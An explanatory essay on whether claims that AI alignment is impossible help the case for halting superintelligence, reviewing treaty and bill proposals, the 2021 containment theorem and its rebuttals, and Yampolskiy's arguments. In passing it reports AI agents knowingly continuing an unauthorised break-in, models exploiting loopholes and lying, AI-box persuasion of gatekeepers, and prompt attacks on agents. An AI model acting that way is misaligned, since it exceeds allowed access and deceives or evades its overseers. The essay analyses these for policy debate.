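# Does claiming that AI alignment is impossible help or hurt the political case for halting AI?

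## What is being claimed, and what a halt needs from the claim

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* notes that many leading AI companies say they aim to within the coming decade. A growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to stop them. They worry that people could permanently lose control of such a system and might not survive. Some of them hold that no method could ever make a superintelligence safe, while others hold only that nobody yet knows how. Both groups ask for much the same law, so it matters which claim makes that law easier to pass and to keep.

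### Alignment, control and superintelligence

Alignment means making an AI system pursue aims that its makers, or people in general, would accept. This is hard partly because developers do not write a system's aims line by line. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the system behaves well on its training examples, and nobody can reliably determine its aims from those numbers. Control is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever its aims. Prison guards control inmates who do not share their aims, whereas a patient under anaesthetic has no control over the surgeon and relies entirely on the surgeon wanting the right thing.

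Both can fail at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found that the agents recognised the attack as unintended and carried on. One agent noted that the task was impossible and that other agents were already carrying out the attack.

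Legislators need a more precise definition of superintelligence than "far exceeds human ability", and they have not settled on one. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first criterion may already cover products on the market. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, from the British campaign group ControlAI, instead covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. If a definition is too easy to meet, opponents can answer the claim that nobody can control a superintelligence by pointing to a system that meets the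 definition and that people control today.

### What a halt is, and who wants one

A halt is a legally enforced stop, temporary or permanent, to developing more capable AI or superintelligence. A conditional ban is a halt that states what somebody must show before governments lift it.

The most detailed design for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.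 The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

Street campaigners make less detailed demands. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in London demanding that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause. A smaller group, Stop AI, favours civil disobedience and wants a permanent, binding international ban, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

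Proposals to halt AI have also reached legislatures. The American bill would ban superintelligence outright, pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The ControlAI draft, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel took up in September 2026, allows life imprisonment. Penalties like these, and the loss of whatever good the technology might have done, need a strong justification.

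### Four claims

Campaigners tend to conflate several justifications. The table lists four, from strongest to weakest. For each, it gives the same claim about babysitters, then the kind of halt that the claim most naturally supports.

| Claim about superintelligence | The same claim about babysitters | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No aligned superintelligence can exist | No babysitter is safe | Permanent |
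| (b) Nobody could ever prove one safe | Nobody can prove that a babysitter will never do harm | Until a proof exists |
| (c) Present methods will not work in the time available | We won't find a good babysitter by seven tonight | For some years |
| (d) Nobody has shown that present methods will work | This babysitter has brought no references | Until someone supplies evidence |

The top row is the impossibility claim, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is well known for defending. The bottom two rows are versions of the unreadiness claim, that nobody now knows how to align or control a superintelligence, though doing so may be possible later.

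No parent can prove that a babysitter will never hurt the child, yet most babysitters never do. The lack of a proof reflects the limits of what the parent can know and doesn't make the babysitter any more dangerous. In the same way, (b) can be true while (a) is false. The weaker claims can also hold while every stronger one fails. For example, a town may have many excellent babysitters but none free by seven, and a babysitter who arrives without references may be the best in town.

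If no aligned superintelligence can exist, the other three claims follow. But (b) does not imply (c), because a company might build a safe system with present methods, through skill or luck, and never be able to prove that it was safe. Showing that such a proof is out of reach therefore doesn't show that the next system will be dangerous.

Computer scientists have good support for a version of (b). Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether that system will always behave acceptably. They also argue that engineers can still build particular systems that are provably aligned. Their simplest example is a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output might be 1.3 or minus 2, neither of which is a valid probability. If the engineer adds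 a last step that forces every output into the range from 0 to 1, the result is always in range, and nobody has to understand the network to be sure of it. The method extends to any system that is certain to finish its calculation. A second program, called a judge, inspects each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to write a judge that captures what people value.

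Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this rescue fails for the systems that matter. An engineer may verify one fixed machine at one moment, but a general system that rewrites itself becomes a different machine, and no algorithm can tell in advance whether every such system will remain safe after its next change. This is about as strong as (b) gets, but it does not establish (a), because Gumbau Mezquita states outright that a system can be safe even when no proof is available.

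Großmann's paper shows how easily the two claims are confused. A reader who sees only the title, which includes the words "neither solvable", will think it claims alignment is impossible. But Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across all the open-ended conditions in which people use AI, and grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Großmann also worries that "human values" vary between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself, so there may be no fixed target for alignment. That would be a problem even if every technical difficulty were solved, but it matters less for control, since people can want an off switch without agreeing on much else.

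Claim (c) is a forecast. Scher and colleagues think that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence, and their main evidence is that developers haven't solved easier problems. Users can still talk models into producing what their makers tried to prevent, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie about it. MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits its prediction to techniques resembling current ones. Sobel does the same in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, writing that if a company builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists".

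Claim (d) doesn't depend on a forecast, and institutions that would never endorse the other claims have said something close to it. A United Nations scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI was outpacing scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel did not conclude from this that governments should halt anything. To support a halt, (d) must be combined with a view about who bears the burden of proof when the possible harm is very large.

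### From the claim to the halt

Advocates often pair a claim with a halt from a different row. Stop AI argues that there can be no experimental evidence that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, and concludes that nobody should ever build one. This uses claim (b) to support a permanent ban, which requires the unstated premise that only a lasting guarantee of safety is acceptable. Parents hire babysitters without such a guarantee, because serious failures are rare and the harm is limited. Campaigners can fairly answer that humanity might not survive a first failure with superintelligence. But the argument for a permanent ban still depends on the premise, and an opponent can reject it.

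The legislation shows a mismatch in the other direction, with open-ended bans defended by more limited claims. Sobel argues from today's methods and quotes with approval the view of Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. But the ControlAI draft names no condition for lifting the prohibition. Sanders also proposes a permanent ban, and he defends it with a question about risk, asking whether people really want a machine that "could act independently of human control". Neither politician needed to claim that alignment is impossible to arrive at an open-ended prohibition, since a later legislature can repeal it if the facts change.

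The case for stopping also does not depend on near-certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues are much more pessimistic than most researchers, but they designed their proposal not to depend on that pessimism. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since societies impose strict rules on nuclear plants and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. On this reasoning, supporters of a halt need to believe that the danger is too high to accept now and that time would help. The impossibility claim strongly supports the first belief but contradicts the second, so people who make it have to argue for a permanent halt instead of a delay.

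A conditional ban can accommodate both camps. PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause until people know how to build powerful systems safely, allows that the problem may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train them. Someone convinced of (a) could sign this without formally giving anything up, because a condition that nobody can meet makes the ban permanent. An advocate may not expect that result. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* suggests resuming when it becomes possible to build provably safe AI, to reassure readers that the world will not lose the benefits of AI forever. If Gumbau Mezquita is right, that reassurance does not hold for general systems that modify themselves.

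Conditions face two serious objections. The first is that somebody has to judge whether developers have met them, and a government under commercial or military pressure may decide too early that they have. This seems to me the best reason for a believer in impossibility to refuse any condition. The second, from Großmann, is that waiting for a solution that may never come can delay measures society already needs, such as making institutions more resilient. That counts against treating alignment as the endpoint, though a government could impose a halt and strengthen its institutions at the same time.

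### Whose belief matters, and how to test the claims

Four audiences matter, and they respond to different things. Voters supply the pressure. Legislators have to write and defend the law. The UK government already opposes Sobel's bill, although Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers had not ruled out narrower measures. AI researchers matter because the other three audiences ask them whether the claim is true. Rival governments matter because a halt in one country does not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China deal without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

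A claim first has to persuade people. In polls that PauseAI cites, 64% to 69% of Americans already support a pause, so a stronger claim has to make voters care enough to act on a view many of them hold. It also has to convince rival governments that they can't win the race. The claim that nobody can ever control AI would do that, but so would Sobel's narrower version, as long as developers still use today's methods.

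The second test is whether the claim survives expert scrutiny. A speaker who overstates loses credibility with an audience that judges the claim exaggerated or wrong, and that is a real risk here because much of the field treats the matter as open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists better methods for alignment and control among its urgent research problems. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including the United States and China, worked on it, which suggests that many experts don't believe alignment is impossible.

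The third question is what happens if part of the claim turns out to be false. Claim (a) is universal, so a single counterexample refutes it, and even a weak one may do political damage. The cat classifier is nowhere near a superintelligence, but it refutes a careless speaker who says that no AI can be provably aligned. The only way to refute claim (d), by contrast, is to show that the methods work, and at that point the halt has served its purpose. Claim (d) is still vulnerable to disputes over what counts as showing that the methods work, and a company with a product to release has a strong incentive to start one.

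The last test is what the claim implies for safety research, meaning technical work on aligning, understanding, testing or controlling AI systems. If (a) is true, most attempts to align a superintelligence are wasted, and the money would do more good in enforcement. If only (b) is true, research can make a disaster less likely but can never rule it out. Under (c) and (d), research eventually ends the halt, so the law has to allow it. Scher and colleagues want a ban, as narrow as possible, on research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Such a ban is awkward to draft because some of what researchers learn about aligning a powerful model is also knowledge about how to build one.

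## The 2021 theorem that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Claim (b), that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe, has real mathematics behind it. The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a short paper from January 2021 in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and four colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. Anyone who wants to tell a parliament that control is mathematically impossible is likely to cite this paper, so the proof is worth going through slowly.

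### The halting problem

A computer program either finishes or runs forever. One that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that starts at ten and keeps adding one until it reaches zero never does. These two are easy to judge by reading them, but others are harder. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1742, is false. Running the program may not settle the question, because if it is still going after a year, it might run forever or stop in the next minute.

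The halting problem is to find one method that can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists. Suppose a company sold a checker that was supposed to do this. A customer could write a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the program's own code, and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. The program loops forever if the checker predicts it will finish, and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, and the same trick defeats any improved version. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no method can answer every case, though many individual cases may be easy.

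Melo and colleagues apply the trick directly to alignment. They describe an AI model that runs the safety checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the checker approves it. They also address the objection that real computers have finite memory, so somebody could in principle check every state of the machine. They reply that the computer doing the checking would have to be far bigger than the one it checked, and that an even bigger computer would then have to check that one.

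### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligence as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the result. Containing it requires two more programs. Harm(R, D) decides whether running R on D would hurt people, and Control(R, D) blocks R if it would and lets it run otherwise. The proof shows that nobody can write Harm.

Imagine a waterworks whose computer can open a chlorine valve. An engineer gives it the following program, where T stands for any other program and I for its input:

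```
Valve(T, I):
    run T on I
    open the chlorine valve
```

T runs sealed off from the world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. The valve opens only if T finishes. If T is the countdown, the valve opens and people are hurt. If T is the program that adds one forever, the computer never reaches the second line. When T is the search through the even numbers, Valve is harmful if the Goldbach conjecture is false and harmless if it is true, so a perfect Harm program would settle the conjecture. In the same way, it would determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs, so a perfect Harm program cannot exist.

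This covers programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine is complex enough to run any program and can do at least one thing that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

They also use Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It generalises Turing's result from halting to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can tell for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because "is superintelligent" is such a property. If they are right, that is a problem for a ban on superintelligence, since enforcers need some way to recognise one.

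### From the proof to the press release

Two of the researchers worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The Max Planck Society's press text, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, reports that the calculations show it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". It later gives the narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. This result falls short of the first claim in at least three ways.

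One is between every program and a particular program. Turing's theorem does not stop anyone from judging the countdown.

Another gap is that the theorem requires the Control program to block everything harmful and let through everything harmless. If it may refuse some harmless programs, containment in this sense becomes easy, because a checker that refuses everything never lets harm through. A more useful checker would approve only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness and refuse the rest, including Valve with the Goldbach search inside it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that their theorem leaves a small but positive error rate in the best case. They do not mention that the errors could all be false alarms, although there might then be a great many.

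Finally, the theorem is about prediction, and control doesn't always require prediction. The waterworks can padlock the valve without solving the halting problem. A real superintelligence might get past the padlock by persuading a member of staff to open it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) recounts five role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, played an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper by text to let him out. He succeeded in three. Five games with a human playing the AI are weak evidence, but they do bear on whether people could keep control, whereas the theorem doesn't address persuasion.

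Alfonseca and colleagues claim less than the headline suggests. They point out that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet everybody is confident for practical purposes that it won't. They write that it is "not obvious" whether superintelligence would allow the same confidence, and computability theory cannot answer the question.

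### The replies

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that a question no procedure can settle for every program can still be settled for particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers routinely predict what specific programs will do, and have even proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

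CSER then questions the assumption used to apply the theorem to superintelligence. A machine that can run any program need not do so. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program by hand, but nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work on for reasons. Developers could also build an AI that never runs arbitrary code.

This objection is logically sound, but it is weaker as a description of how companies build AI, because their AI agents routinely write and run new programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated it, arguing that formal verification only works for narrow classes of programs, such as train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within such limits. But they say only that this "seems unavoidable" and don't prove it. The disagreement is therefore over whether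 a system can be restricted enough to check and still be worth building, which is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't answer. CSER concedes that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, disputes the use of Rice's theorem. The theorem covers only what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for which input, and not how the program works. For example, it doesn't apply to whether a program has exactly twelve internal states, which anyone can check by counting them. Fox argues that speed is part of intelligence, since ChatGPT would have impressed people less if each reply had taken a year. Speed depends on how a program works, so Rice's theorem alone cannot show that intelligence is undecidable.

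Fox seems right about this, and the point helps anyone drafting rules for a halt. The MIRI treaty sets its limit as a number of arithmetic operations, which inspectors can count without deciding whether the resulting system is superintelligent.

Fox's criticism is weaker on containment. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, but prefers a stricter definition, under which a contained machine must also not leak dangerous information while it works, for instance by writing a secret into memory and then erasing it. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that definition, but Fox suspects that containment is still undecidable. The valve trick suggests the same. A program can run T without exposing any secrets and then print a secret if T finishes. Deciding whether that program is contained again requires solving the halting problem. The main proof about harm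 doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, because it follows directly from Turing's result.

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and try to work around it. They start from the fact that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps, so each pass through it is certain to end. The same is true of any finite stack of such layers. More generally, if engineers start from parts with a proved property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, every machine they build has that property. Infinitely many machines can be built this way, and finding them doesn't require a universal checker.

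If a network is certain to finish and its input has a fixed length of L bits, someone could in principle check it by trying all 2^L inputs. In practice there are too many to try, since a message of 100 characters takes about 800 bits, which allows more than 10^240 possible messages. This is why they prefer a judge that inspects each output as it appears.

Loops make this harder. A chatbot produces text piece by piece until it generates a marker that means "end", and it might never do so, which is why developers cap the length. An AI agent runs the chatbot inside another loop, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time may miss a harmful plan whose steps each look innocent. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps, though they grant that this limit would reduce what the system can do. They also stress that making alignment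 decidable does not make a system aligned, since engineers could use the same method to build one that is provably misaligned.

These replies show that the 2021 theorem does not rule out a safe superintelligence. They do not show how to build one, because the systems companies train are not made from proved parts and nobody can yet write the judge.

### Newer impossibility results

Later papers draw stronger conclusions, but from stronger assumptions. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility" and opens with a paradox. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, but that teaching a machine to be safe takes examples that only such a list could supply. The same reasoning would imply that networks cannot learn to recognise cats, because nobody can list the rules for that either, yet they do learn it from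 examples. Yao can fairly say that they learn it imperfectly, and that imperfect learning is not good enough for some systems.

The argument relies on that demand for near-perfection. Yao sets out four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers on a large set of inputs.
- Safety means a guarantee for every possible input, with no credit for good average behaviour.
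- More alignment error never means less risk.
- Society tolerates less and less error as systems become more powerful, until the permitted error approaches zero.

To show why tiny errors matter, Yao imagines an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in every billion decisions. It would fail about every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. Yao treats each failure as a catastrophe.

Yao's most solid result concerns how much computation it takes to check that an AI system is safe. Yao shows how to turn any logical formula into an AI system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values its variables can take. One combination that makes the formula false proves the system unsafe, but the only sure way to confirm that none exists may be to check them all. A formula with 300 yes-or-no variables has more combinations than there are atoms in the observable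 universe. Problems of this type are called coNP-complete.

Yao defends focusing on worst cases by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would look for the inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input. But the hardness result is about the worst system that anyone could submit for checking, and a developer can choose to submit one that is easier to check.

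The geometric argument is weaker. Yao claims that safe settings of a network's numbers have zero volume in the space of possible settings, so training will almost surely miss them. Yet in Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (about 186) met the safety threshold. If safe policies had zero volume, a random sample should have contained none. Rarity alone is also weak evidence that training will miss safe settings, since training routinely finds settings that produce grammatical English, though hardly any random setting does.

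Yao opens by calling alignment through machine learning a logical contradiction, but later writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility". The results leave a choice between limiting capability, accepting risk that nobody can verify, and inventing new methods of making AI safe. A campaigner for a halt could use the paper to argue for limiting capability, while an opponent could quote the option of inventing new methods.

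Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a different theorem, Gödel's result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines alignment narrowly, as processing acceptable requests and blocking forbidden ones. Vassilev concludes that some forbidden requests will get past any fixed set of guardrails.

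The proof considers statements of the form "no program of length n or less can print this forbidden request". If a checker could prove one of these for a very large n, a short program could search the forbidden requests and possible proofs for the first request with such a proof, and print it. This program would be much shorter than n, because writing down n takes very little space (a million needs only 20 bits). It would then have printed a request that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore cannot prove some true statements about forbidden requests.

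The conclusion about guardrails doesn't seem to follow. The unprovable statement is about how far the request can be compressed, which a filter doesn't need to know to block it. The search also goes through the forbidden requests one at a time, which presupposes a program that can recognise them. Vassilev's better evidence comes from tests published in 2025, in which attackers using only prompts almost always succeeded against AI agents. Vassilev also notes that the theorem gives attackers no method of attack and that defenders can make attacks harder by updating the rules.

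### Limits that people proved and limits that people assumed

A more advanced computer won't overturn Turing's theorem. Fox argues that even a machine that exploited all of physics could at best calculate faster, and still couldn't compute what a Turing machine cannot. Other famous limits were only strong beliefs, and some of those beliefs were undermined in 2026.

Multiplication is the clearest example. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that about n log n steps would be enough. For numbers a million bits long, that is very roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually found an algorithm that does this, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. CNRS, the French research organisation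 where van der Hoeven worked, pointed out at the time that nobody had proved a quicker method was impossible.

Then, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a faster method for multiplying integers (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that the old bound had been "widely believed to be optimal" and that this result, unlike most of the others, was not supposed to be true. It ended a belief that specialists had held for decades, although the improvement is tiny. The new method lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 minus 2^−182, which saves less than one part in 10^54 for numbers of a billion bits.

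Later that month OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard family of logic puzzles takes exponentially longer to solve as the puzzles grow. Many other hardness results depended on it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. Someone who had cited the hypothesis to show that a task was hopeless could no longer rely on it, even though the task remained just as hopeless on every existing computer.

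This matters for *The Alignment Trap* because coNP-completeness doesn't show that checking is slow without a further assumption. That assumption is usually P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) still treated P ≠ NP as unproved but thought a proof was "not far". Yao's stronger claim, that the computation needed for checking grows exponentially, needs an assumption more like the one that has just failed.

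AI has been proving limits as well as breaking them. In the same post, Aaronson described a proof that the best exponent for multiplying large grids of numbers is exactly 9/4, when many experts had expected 2. Another proof settled the minimum number of steps needed for the Fourier transform, a calculation used in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this minimum applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, so the theorem doesn't cover methods that work differently.

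The claim that no aligned superintelligence can exist is an unproven belief, like the one about multiplication that turned out to be false, and it has had far less expert agreement. Nobody has proved that alignment is possible either.

### What a campaign can build on a theorem

An opponent can answer a theorem by rejecting one of its assumptions, without having to show that the danger is small. The first prominent rebuttal of the 2021 result came from CSER, which studies catastrophic risks and takes this one seriously. It replied because popular summaries were presenting the paper as proof that complex AI cannot be safe, which, if true, would have been a reason to move money out of formal verification and AI safety research. An overstated claim had taken up the time of its natural allies and obliged them to argue in public against a conclusion that sounded like their own.

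A less friendly opponent can reply even more easily that the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence, and nobody wants to ban phones. The campaigner then has to explain why superintelligence is different, for instance because it might look for ways around its safeguards. There are good arguments of this kind, but they don't need the theorem, and the campaigner would have done better to start with them. An audience that has just seen the argument from the theorem fail may assume that the others fail too. Yampolskiy's longer list of limits and Stop AI's demand for proof of permanent safety carry the same risk.

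The theorem is more useful against a company or minister who promises a future test that will certify any AI system as safe or unsafe, because Turing's result shows that no such test can always be right. A conditional ban should therefore not wait for such a test. A workable law would require each developer to supply evidence about its own system, and would refuse permission for any system too opaque to analyse.

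## Roman Yampolskiy's argument and whether it makes safety research pointless

The 2021 theorem allows for a superintelligence that is safe even though nobody can prove it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no such system can exist. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) gathers arguments from more than a dozen fields for this conclusion, which is claim (a). In the same paper, Yampolskiy asks for more funding for safety research, but a magazine article that relied on the paper concluded that safety research only makes things worse.

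### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. His main argument is that people can have more safety only by giving up some control, and vice versa. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

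Suppose a passenger says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car. Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control the passenger might have:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: the car pulls over at the first safe place.
- Aligned control: the car guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs the exercise.

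With each step down the list, the car understands more and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy tries to show that the first and last options fail, then argues that the ones in between share their problems.

Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing an old proposal of Yudkowsky's that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown wiser together. He replies that these improved people would not be us. They might even decide that humanity should die out, and an AI that served them would be overruling everyone alive. This is a serious objection, but he also compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, who don't control their parents and are much safer for having them. That is an example of alignment without control. Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", so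 even a perfect proof that control is impossible would not show that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

### The "Disobey!" paradox

Yampolskiy offers a short proof against explicit control, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Somebody gives the AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has again failed to follow the order. He concludes that nobody controls the AI in either case.

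When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that its arguments were "primarily about grossly non-central semantics", meaning they relied on an odd sense of words like "control". The reader agreed that controlling a superintelligence is a severe problem, but denied that the post had proved control impossible.

The objection is right. If the passenger shouts "Disobey me!" and the car answers that it can't make sense of the order, the passenger has lost no control, because the car will still stop when told to. The paradox doesn't depend on intelligence either, since a sergeant could shout the same thing at a recruit and the army would still control the recruit. An engineer can also avoid the problem by building a machine that accepts only a fixed list of commands. Yampolskiy points out that "Disobey!" is one of a family of contradictory orders,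 but people don't need to give any of them. The paradox doesn't show that a superintelligence would refuse to switch off, which is an order people do need to be able to give.

The same reader complained that the argument deals with two extremes and dismisses everything in between. Even if both extremes are bad, something between them may be acceptable. Yampolskiy says implicit and aligned control trade safety against control and guarantee neither. That may well be true, but the lack of a guarantee only supports claim (b), that nobody could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He even allows that a system at the right balance could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

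### Limits from other fields

Another reader, Linda Linsefors, told von Wendt and Ellen that they had picked some of the weakest parts of the paper and understated the value of its survey of impossibility results, which covers fields from control theory to astronomy. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence would require solving several problems that mathematicians have proved unsolvable.

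One of these concerns fairness. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag borrowers who it predicts will default, and wants to treat two groups fairly. It might want the AI to wrongly flag good borrowers equally often in both groups, to miss bad borrowers equally often in both groups, and to make a flag mean the same risk of default in both groups. Unless the predictions are perfect or both groups default at the same rate, no system can meet all three conditions. So no one can guarantee an AI that is fair in every sense, but the bank can still decide which conditions matter most and meet those.

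The result from control theory seems more relevant. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of whatever it regulates. Yampolskiy adds that people cannot model a superintelligence. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and a worse one may be good enough, just as a beekeeper can manage a hive without a model of what each bee will do.

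He also argues that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone able to do so would be just as intelligent. That is plausible, but a chess beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still be confident that the grandmaster will win. To control a machine, people need to predict whether it will do certain harmful things, which may be much easier than predicting everything it does. It may still be too hard, and his argument doesn't show whether it is.

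Most of the theorems in the survey have this weakness. They rule out a perfect voting system, a perfect predictor or a perfect test, but even together they do not rule out a system that is safe enough.

Yampolskiy gives a more practical answer to the objection that Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs, while developers could design a particular program to be safe. He accepts that they could in theory, but doubts that they will. He notes that about 10,000 people attend a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop. If those 100 are ten times as productive as everyone else, they do about 9% of the work, which leaves a 91% chance that the first general AI comes from people who did not design it for safety. The estimate is very rough, but it depends on how many people work on safety, which can change. With 1,000 safety researchers among the 10,000, the same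 calculation gives a 53% chance that the first general AI comes from people who did design it for safety.

Finally, Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible, because nobody has shown him a proof or even a promising prototype. This is a reasonable demand to make of a company that wants to build a superintelligence. But the lack of a proof or prototype doesn't show that control is impossible, since there may be a solution that nobody has found. The paper quotes Yudkowsky's warning against calling safe AI impossible before studying the problem closely.

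### What the paper recommends

The paper's claims get stronger as it goes on. In the abstract, Yampolskiy writes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". In the introduction, he adds that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe. An earlier version, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020), opens with the same two claims. In the conclusion of the 2022 paper, he claims that a safe design is missing because "no such design is possible; it doesn't exist".

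Yampolskiy's recommendations fit the milder wording. He says governments should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI, and developers should look into collections of narrow systems that each do one kind of task. He insists that safety researchers should not use his results as an excuse to give up. He wants more people and funding for the field, because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". He also notes that pessimism about the problem may discourage researchers and draw resources away from it.

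### The claim in Scientific American

Tam Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, drew a different lesson in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt wrote it soon after OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, before GPT-5 was released.

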